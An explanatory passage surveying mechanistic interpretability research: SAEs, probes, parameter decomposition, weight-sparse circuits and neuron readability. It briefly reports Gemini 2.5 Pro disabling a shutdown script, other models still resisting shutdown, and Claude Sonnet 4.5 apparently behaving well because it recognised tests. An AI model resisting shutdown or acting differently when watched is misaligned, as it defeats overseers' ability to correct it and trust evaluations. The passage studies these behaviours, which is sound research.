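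Another example is how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line that ended in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhyme in advance, and interventions confirmed it. The method was closely related to SAEs. Precise latents mattered because a latent for animals in general could not have shown that the model had already chosen a word.

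An unreliable latent does much less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose 10% of headlines are about protests, readers click on 3% of these and 2% of the others, and a latent for protests is active on only 60% of the protest headlines. As a detector, it misses 40% of protest headlines. But the click rate is still 3% where the latent is active and about 2.04% where it is not, so the pattern is almost as visible as with a perfect latent. Once researchers notice the pattern, they can label the headlines directly and test it without the SAE.

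This is a good reason to value short, readable parts even if they are not the network's true units. The latents give researchers a manageable list of candidates, and a separate test shows which are right. This also fits DeepMind's experience, where the latents were more useful for finding faults in the data than for detecting harmful requests.

The division has exceptions, and Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge some positive results for SAEs on known concepts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda, Engels and colleagues in December 2025, mentions a positive result for detecting personal information, though the SAE did worse than the other method when the data were only in English. Simple methods can also compete with SAEs at discovery. In one exercise, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to find it. Marks reported that searching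 the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

### Can a system this complex have a short explanation?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott used DeepMind's result as evidence for a much broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather and to human minds, which scientists do not explain molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. Their case against short mechanistic explanations runs roughly as follows:

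1. People can work with an explanation only if it is short enough to grasp, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte.
2. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and the model needs much of this complexity to perform as well as it does. If a paragraph could capture its behaviour, developers could have built a far smaller model.
3. A short explanation must therefore leave out much of what the model does, especially in unusual cases that no simple rule covers.
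4. Unusual cases are often where the risks arise.
5. Therefore, short explanations of a model's mechanisms are a poor basis for safety, and researchers should put fewer resources into looking for them.

This argument holds up well for explanations of a whole model. The size of the weights overstates how much complexity a model needs, and Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers. But a terabyte of weights compressed a millionfold would still be a thousand times longer than a kilobyte. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* also supports the argument with a theorem that complete and faithful explanations have a minimum length.

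The conclusion is less certain for explanations with a narrower purpose. To predict the effect of one intervention, we only need to know what is relevant to it. In the discussion of SAEs, Marks made the related argument that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

Nanda and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Researchers suspected that the model was recognising the tests and behaving well to pass them. They built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations to suppress this recognition. The rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though the researchers knew very little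 about the mechanism.

In a second case, DeepMind's researchers did not need access to the network's internals to explain its behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of tasks. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. If this short explanation is right, the behaviour should stop when the prompt makes clear that shutdown takes priority. When the researchers added this instruction, Gemini always complied.

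Both explanations have the kind of limits Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. The steering vector might also encode concepts related to misalignment, which could cause some of the bad behaviour on their own, though Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened. The explanation of Gemini's behaviour did not fully apply to other models, since some coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same prompt change. A short explanation can therefore support a particular prediction without ruling out failures nobody has tested for.

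The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat short explanations as guarantees, but not a reason to stop using them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would probably accept much of this. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Subtracting a steering vector is one such method. They disagree mainly with researchers who hope to explain a whole model by working up from its smallest parts.

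### Judging methods by tasks

The DeepMind team once shared that hope. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal, though it still considers that one reasonable bet among several. Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then find a proxy task, meaning a task on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. A proxy task can be about understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour.

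The Google DeepMind team uses its own work on SAEs as its main example of what goes wrong without tasks such as detecting harmful requests. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. They reduced this error but could not say what a given error meant for anything they wanted to do. They report that they learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful requests.

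A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test full of such cases but miss more careful deception. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep checking whether success on the proxy task would still be evidence of progress towards the real goal.

Under the programme, researchers should prefer a short or sparse explanation only where it helps with a task. But Nanda and colleagues do advise trying simple methods (prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering and probing) before more elaborate ones, because simple methods are quicker to try and leave less room for mistakes.

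A simple method does not always give a simple explanation. A dense probe, for example, is quick to train but hard to read. A probe that uses 20 SAE latents is easier to read, but it is simpler than the dense probe only if we leave out the SAE it depends on. An SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B has over 100 million weights, while the dense probe has a few thousand.

The team can accept incomplete explanations partly because of how it views networks. It suggests that they have some legible structure, which drives much of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team's successes have come from the legible structure, and it is willing to ignore the long tail or look for limits on its effects. Hendrycks and Hiscott see the danger in that long tail.

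Defenders of the more ambitious goal draw the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and Hiscott. Researchers such as Leo Gao argue that only full understanding could rule out hidden failures, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Gao accepts that current tools fall far short, and proposes starting with lenient measures of faithfulness and tightening them as methods improve. Although Gao's argument does not show that full understanding is possible, the pragmatists' successes do not refute it, because none of them shows that a model is free of hidden failures.

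### What the team did in 2026

In January 2026, members of the team published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues), which describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The simplest probes generalised poorly from short training inputs to very long ones, and training on very long inputs takes a lot of compute.

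One reason is that many probes average their scores over the whole input. Suppose each word of a harmful passage scores 10 and every other word scores −1. A 20-word passage in a 100-word prompt gives an average of 1.2, which is above zero, so the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 20,000 words, the same passage gives an average of about −0.99, and the probe misses it. Taking the highest score instead gives 10 in both cases.

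Kramár and colleagues built several new designs on this idea. The probe they selected first passes the activations through a small neural network, then computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Its error was comparable to that of a language model classifying the same prompts, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Error fell further when a language model classified the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. But the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

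This work follows the advice to add complexity only when simpler methods fail. It also makes the team's probes less readable, since nobody can easily say what the selected probe responds to. An automated search found another design that performed well, which suggests that people may not need to choose a probe's structure.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

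Lindsey also gives a reason to expect some of the simplest methods to become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what the model does. DeepMind's researchers explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning. If Gemini had written down less, they might have had to examine its activations.

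## Decomposing a language model's weights into simple parts

SAEs and probes work with a network's activations, which are the results of its computations. Some researchers instead try to explain the weights, which help carry out those computations. *Paper Summary*, the interpretability company Goodfire's short account of its own method, compares the weights to a program's code. In this comparison, an SAE describes values the program produced while running, but readers still have to work out the code.

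Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed Goodfire's method, argue that this gap causes practical problems. A description of activations doesn't show which weights to edit to change a behaviour, and it is a poor guide to how the network will act on a different kind of data.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the first version of the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They looked for a network's mechanisms in its weights because that is where training puts them. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. This knowledge may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues expect a single pattern of weights to hold it. Changing that pattern should change the output on text about the colour of the sky, while subtracting it from the weights should make no difference on any other text. They wanted the shortest description of the mechanisms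 used on each input, an aim they share with the researchers who count bits for SAEs.

### Splitting a matrix

A network stores its weights in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. The current method rewrites each matrix W as a sum:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one part, a rank-one matrix that reads from the direction V and writes to the direction U. Given the activations a, the part computes the number V · a and multiplies U by that number.

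The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two parts. Part A reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 2), so both of its rows are (2, 2). Part B reads (1, −1) and writes (1, −1), so its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

| Activations | Part A's output | Part B's output | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

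If the network only produces activations like those in the top two rows, it needs only one part at a time. We could also have split the matrix by rows, with one part for (3, 1) and another for (1, 3). Those parts add up to the same matrix, but the network would need both every time. So if we prefer fewer active parts, we choose A and B. A matrix can also have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

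### Four requirements, and a decomposition that cheats

Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that meet four requirements:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. Few parts matter on any one input.
3. On that input, we can remove the other parts in any combination, wholly or partly, and the output stays about the same.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, we could call the whole network one part. The need for the third is less obvious, and Bushnaq and colleagues explain it with a counterexample. For every data point, they invent a set of weights that gives the right output on that point, and count it as the only part that matters there. They then add one more part, which never matters, to make up the difference between the invented parts and the real weights.

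For example, a tiny network might multiply its two inputs by the weights 2 and 3 and add the results. If the data are the inputs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the correct outputs are 5, 8 and 7. We can invent the parts (5, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 7), each of which gives the right output on its own data point. These add up to (13, 7), so the leftover part has to be (−11, −4) to bring the total back to (2, 3).

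This decomposition meets the first two requirements because its four parts add up to (2, 3) and each input uses only one of them. The obvious split into (2, 0) and (0, 3) uses two parts on every input, so it looks less simple if we count active parts. But we can build this decomposition without looking inside the network. It is a lookup table of the data, so we can't use it to predict what the network would do with a new input.

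The table below shows what happens on the input (1, 1) when we leave some of the supposedly irrelevant parts in place.

| Parts kept | Combined weights | Output (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) only | (5, 0) | 5 |
| All four | (2, 3) | 5 |
| (5, 0) and (8, 0) | (13, 0) | 13 |
| (5, 0) and (0, 7) | (5, 7) | 12 |
| (5, 0) and the leftover part | (−6, −4) | −10 |

The invented decomposition passes if we remove all the other parts or none of them, but fails if we remove only some. To satisfy the third requirement, we would have to count all four parts as mattering on every input, and the invented decomposition would then be less sparse than the obvious one.

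The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. If two sets of parts each explain the output on a different text, using both sets together should still give the right output on each text. The invented parts for (1, 1) and (1, 2) together give 13 on both inputs, when the answers should be 5 and 8. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from explaining single inputs to explaining whole behaviours, and eventually the whole network.

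### Three versions of the method

Researchers can't test every combination of removals, and the three versions of the method differ mainly in how they approximate that test.

| Version | What each part is | How it decides which parts matter | What training removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based (January 2025) | A full set of weights for the network | A gradient-based estimate, keeping the top k parts | All the other parts at once |
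| Stochastic (June 2025) | One rank-one matrix | A learned predictor | Random amounts of the other parts |
| Adversarial, or VPD (2026) | One rank-one matrix | A larger learned predictor | Random amounts, and the most damaging amounts that a search can find |

Braun and colleagues tested the attribution-based version only on toy networks with known mechanisms. It recovered those mechanisms, but each part took up as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and someone had to guess in advance how many parts an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) fixed these problems by using the smaller parts and the learned predictor. For each input, the predictor gives each part an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays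 whole and a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount.

This version separated the mechanisms of toy networks on which the attribution-based version had failed, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. On language models, though, random removal was too weak a test. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removal alone, a deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

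Suppose 100 unneeded parts each shift an output slightly, half of them by +0.1 and half by −0.1. If we keep each part with probability one half, the total shift is typically about 0.5 in either direction. If we keep only the positive ones, the total shift is 5. VPD therefore trains the parts against an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the removals that do the most damage.

The example also shows why the adversary needs limits. We would expect small shifts of this kind from overlapping mechanisms in superposition, and they normally cancel out. An adversary that could choose a new combination of removals for every input could always exploit these shifts, making parts that the network hardly uses seem important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the adversary to use the same removals across many inputs, so that it finds systematic faults rather than accidents of a single text.

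VPD also tightened the definition of simplicity. A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated mechanisms that the network uses on different texts, and the team saw signs of this in some decompositions. The usual count of active parts doesn't discourage it. A merged part that matters on 1,000 tokens adds 1,000 to the count, and so do two separate parts that matter on 500 each. The new penalty for a part that matters on n tokens is roughly

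n × log₂(1 + n).

The penalty is now about 9,970 for the merged part and 8,970 for the two separate parts, so separating them gives the lower penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues partly justify this formula by description length. Errors in a part do more total damage the more often the network uses it, so a frequently used part needs more bits of precision. But they arrived at the formula largely by trial and error.

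### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the tables that convert between tokens and activations, so the decomposition covers 28 million parameters in 24 matrices. It produced 9,972 active parts, and an average token needs 205 of them.

The original model's loss was 2.71. Removing the leftover weights but keeping all the parts raised it to 2.72. Keeping only the parts that the predictor marked as relevant raised it to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The comparable figure for the GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents was 10%, and that SAE replaced the activations at only one point in the model. This comparison assumes that training was similarly efficient for both models.

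A full explanation needs the 205 parts and a way to know which 205 to use. The predictor that selects them is a large transformer. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that it has more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model they were explaining.

They compared VPD with transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output using a sparse dictionary of latents. Its structure differs from the layer's, so it may compute functions that the layer could not. Any combination of VPD's parts, by contrast, is a possible set of weights for the original network.

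When the team replaced all four layers of neurons, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts. They cite Occam's razor for preferring the method that needs fewer objects, if the objects are about equally complex. That condition is hard to check, since one of VPD's parts contains more numbers than a latent in an ordinary transcoder. VPD still did better when they counted active parameters instead. But VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained on the output of each layer. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although VPD held up better than the transcoders on objectives it had not been trained on.

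To compare readability, the team showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked the model to pick the odd one out. VPD's parts did about as well as ordinary transcoder latents once the team ignored parts with an importance below 0.1. One part responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

VPD also found structure that researchers had struggled to describe with SAEs and transcoders. Transformers move information between words with attention heads, and researchers usually study one head at a time. In this model, several heads in the same layer attend to the previous few words. VPD attributed this behaviour to a single pair of parts that spans these heads, rather than to the individual heads built into the architecture. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing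 other parts of the same kind had little effect.

Feature splitting was much less of a problem for VPD than for activation methods. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders larger dictionaries, the number of latents in use grew almost proportionally. They also ran VPD with between half and four times as many available parts, but the number in use (by a slightly different definition) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. We would expect this from the third requirement. If VPD split one mechanism into many special cases, the unused cases would sometimes stay switched on and spoil the output, like the invented parts in the lookup table.

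### Editing the weights by hand

If VPD's parts are real mechanisms, people should be able to edit them with predictable results. In the matrix example, suppose we change what part B writes from (1, −1) to (0, 5). This edit changes the output only when part B is active. On the activations (1, −1), the output changes from (2, −2) to (0, 10). On (1, 1), part B reads zero, so the output is still (4, 4).

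Bushnaq and colleagues also manually edited a part that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o", and the edited model turned emoticons into surprised faces. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the model's predictions less than the manual edit did on text near the emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed them less on both.

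The team calls the example cherry-picked, since the model happened to have several parts devoted to emoticons. It still supports the decomposition, because the researchers predicted the effect of the edit from what they knew about one part. *Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, similarly reports better results when training changed just the one part whose description mentioned only German.

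### Where the decomposition breaks

In the evaluation, an adversary looked for harmful combinations of parts that the predictor had marked as irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is 0 when two models predict the same probabilities and increases as their predictions differ more.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
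| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the original model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of 44%. At 40.2, the probability would be about three in a billion billion. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts does far more harm than making every token equally likely.

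Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, because even a good decomposition could fail against an adversary that exploits random noise. They suggest requiring only that the parts withstand the removals people are likely to make in practice. They suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible, but they don't know how robust one must be before explanations of single inputs can be reliably combined into an account of the whole network.

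Adversarial testing, though imperfect, exposed misleading explanations, including a very small one. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket, ">". The team searched for a small set of parts that could make this prediction with all the others removed, and found 14. That set failed completely when an adversary could restore some of the removed parts. On a shorter version of the prompt, a search that accounted for the adversary kept 162 parts.

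Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts doubt on most other methods of finding small subnetworks, since few of them use an adversary. Removing everything outside a circuit tests only one combination, and that combination may work because the effects of several important parts happen to cancel out.

### Which description should be short?

Bushnaq and colleagues have a more basic doubt about their measure of simplicity. Researchers use SAEs to find short descriptions of activations, and VPD to find short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. But they want a short description of the computation, which includes what the network's nonlinear steps do with the results.

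A decomposition could have few simple parts and still leave out most of the explanation. Suppose that part A adds 2 to a neuron's input, part B subtracts 3, and the neuron replaces negative totals with zero. The neuron's activation is 2 with A alone, and zero with B alone or with both. Listing A and B takes few bits, but the list omits the fact that B prevents A from activating the neuron. An explanation of the neuron has to include that rule, and a layer in which many parts affect many neurons might need a great many such rules.

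The diagrams that Bushnaq and colleagues drew for particular predictions show how strongly one part influences another, but they don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. They also took a first look at how parts interact inside neurons, and found hints that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, though they describe this evidence as far from definitive.

They acknowledge that rank-one matrices and the frequency penalty are only proxies for simplicity, and that they have no reason to think these are the best ones. There is no general measure of how simple a part's computation is, so one of the four requirements lacks an agreed definition. This weakens the argument that parts meeting all four must be the network's true mechanisms. The other three requirements are easier to test, and the lookup table shows that the rule about removals, not simplicity,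 excludes many false explanations.

### Building simplicity in during training

Another way to get simple parts is to train a network to have them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this with language models trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

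They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every neuron and channel outside it at its average value. At any level of task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

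The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone might have found it without knowing the task in advance.

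The explanation of a circuit for nested lists led to a prediction that it wasn't designed to make. The model must close either one bracket or two, and it measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a flat one. It made this error when tested, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, and it suggests that dense models may use a similar method.

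Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train new models as a drawback the team accepted to get clean circuits.

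A clean circuit in a sparse model doesn't explain the dense model that people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect, and they call both experiments preliminary.

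### Small circuits that mislead

Small circuits can be unfaithful even when the network is sparse. In *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar sparse models on children's stories and confirmed that they usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. Drori then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she". The search had evidently built an ability that the model did not have.

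In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one male and one female character. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender, which is the right rule, or the one opposite to the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right word an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they had captured a rule that could not explain the model's behaviour.

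Drori blames the circuit search, not sparse training, and advises against judging circuits only by size and performance. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful, even though such circuits needed around 100 nodes. In the comments, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition suggested VPD's remedy, which is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always removing all of them.

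Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights, rather than circuits, have a describable role. For each sampled weight, they had a language model write a short rule for when it matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, keeping the weight only in those places had to recover at least 75% of what the model lost without it, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text. Keeping the weight only where the rule did not apply had to recover at most 25%.

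On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in one of Drori's reliably passed the test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that works. The test also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does.

It may be possible to get sparse connections without training a sparse model from scratch. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. When they replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 and adjusted the remaining weights, the loss was 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the beginning,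 with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text.

Yan and colleagues also tried VPD on a single GPT-2 matrix. The original version never became accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits. A variant trained to reproduce the matrix's output was accurate enough, but its circuits needed more connections than those from their own method. Counting connections favors their method, which limits connections directly, whereas VPD's rank-one parts may connect to every dimension. In their comparison with sparse training, about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with one in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models, so it doesn't show that their method can produce circuits as clean as the one for closing strings.

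## Reading neurons directly instead of a learned decomposition

SAEs, parameter decomposition and sparse training all give researchers a new set of parts to study, but they need extra training, which a network's own neurons do not. Neurons would therefore be the simplest parts to use, at least in this respect, if people could read them. In late 2026 several researchers argued that people can read most neurons.

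### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, lists three observations that turned the field away from neurons. First, single neurons fire on many unrelated inputs, and automated descriptions of them often fit poorly or change with the dataset. Second, networks appear to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. Third, some abilities, such as recalling a fact, appear to involve many neurons at once.

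*What are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers ruled out sleekness as the hidden theme in neurons that respond to both cats and cars. A neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but these neurons did not.

Superposition explained these results and gave researchers a reason to stop studying neurons. If a network that has too few neurons combines unrelated concepts only because they rarely interfere, many combinations would work almost equally well. The mixture in any one neuron would then be close to arbitrary, and researchers would have to untangle it before they could learn anything from it.

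### Branching concepts

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, by then at Goodfire, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and the field had misread this evidence.

He now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). As with sleekness, if the neuron detects a V shape, other objects with that shape should excite it, and the shape should also explain why cat legs excited it in *Zoom In*.

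Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector's signal spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019 he and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a spare combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there. He knows of no other published circuit that would show this kind of storage.

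Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer had been interpretable, which he blames on faults in the architecture and weak tools. When he kept the size and training data the same but used later improvements to the architecture, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have put more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

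Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's concept grows offshoots during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

This idea needs a control, because people can connect almost any two concepts through a chain of plausible steps. Raters could judge a neuron's actual triggers alongside random sets of triggers without knowing which were which. Watching a neuron grow during training, as Cammarata has done, is better evidence than a connection someone thinks of afterwards.

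### Counting a neuron's jobs

Neurons in current language models work slightly differently from the car detector, which could not have a negative activation. A typical neuron computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),  where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the list of activations the neuron reads, and g and u are two lists of weights. The part with g acts as a gate. If g · x is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u · x is 3 and about −5.3 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −2, the gate is nearly closed, and the size of the activation is only about 0.7 for either value of u · x. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

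Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%. Because he counts poles rather than neurons, a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

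In 2023, neurons looked much less interpretable. The median neuron that Bricken and colleagues scored got 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have improved since then, but the standard has also changed.

Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the layer, on how many weak activations are included, and on what counts as a single thing, such as similar idioms in two languages. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that had seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, considering strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats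 the overall score as a rough indication and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

Bricken and colleagues warned that looking only at strong activations can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning. Ignoring weak activations is therefore justified only if the network hardly uses them.

### Testing neurons in a larger model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), which accompanies Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, many neurons are grouped into experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

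If the original loss were 2, a 2.9% rise would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability. That change is modest, but a small percentage rise in loss can still mean that the model has lost a lot of ability, as it did with VPD.

The result does support the focus on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. However, zeroing all the weak activations at once tests only one combination, and the adversarial tests of VPD showed that other combinations can do far more harm.

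Tigges and colleagues also found a way to count a neuron's functions that relies less on human judgments of which texts are alike. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

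Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. They tested the descriptions in several ways, including these three.

| Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use the description to judge whether the neuron fires in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Use the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and see how much of the damage from removing the neuron this repairs | The most damage that could be repaired | 73% of that amount |
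| Use the description to write text that excites the neuron | The strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger than anything in the corpus |

The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks because random text is an easy comparison. A description of the Colorado neuron as responding to "places in the American West" would rule out most random passages, even if the neuron did not fire for Utah. Accuracy also means less when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 49,950, so the neuron would fire strongly in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages.

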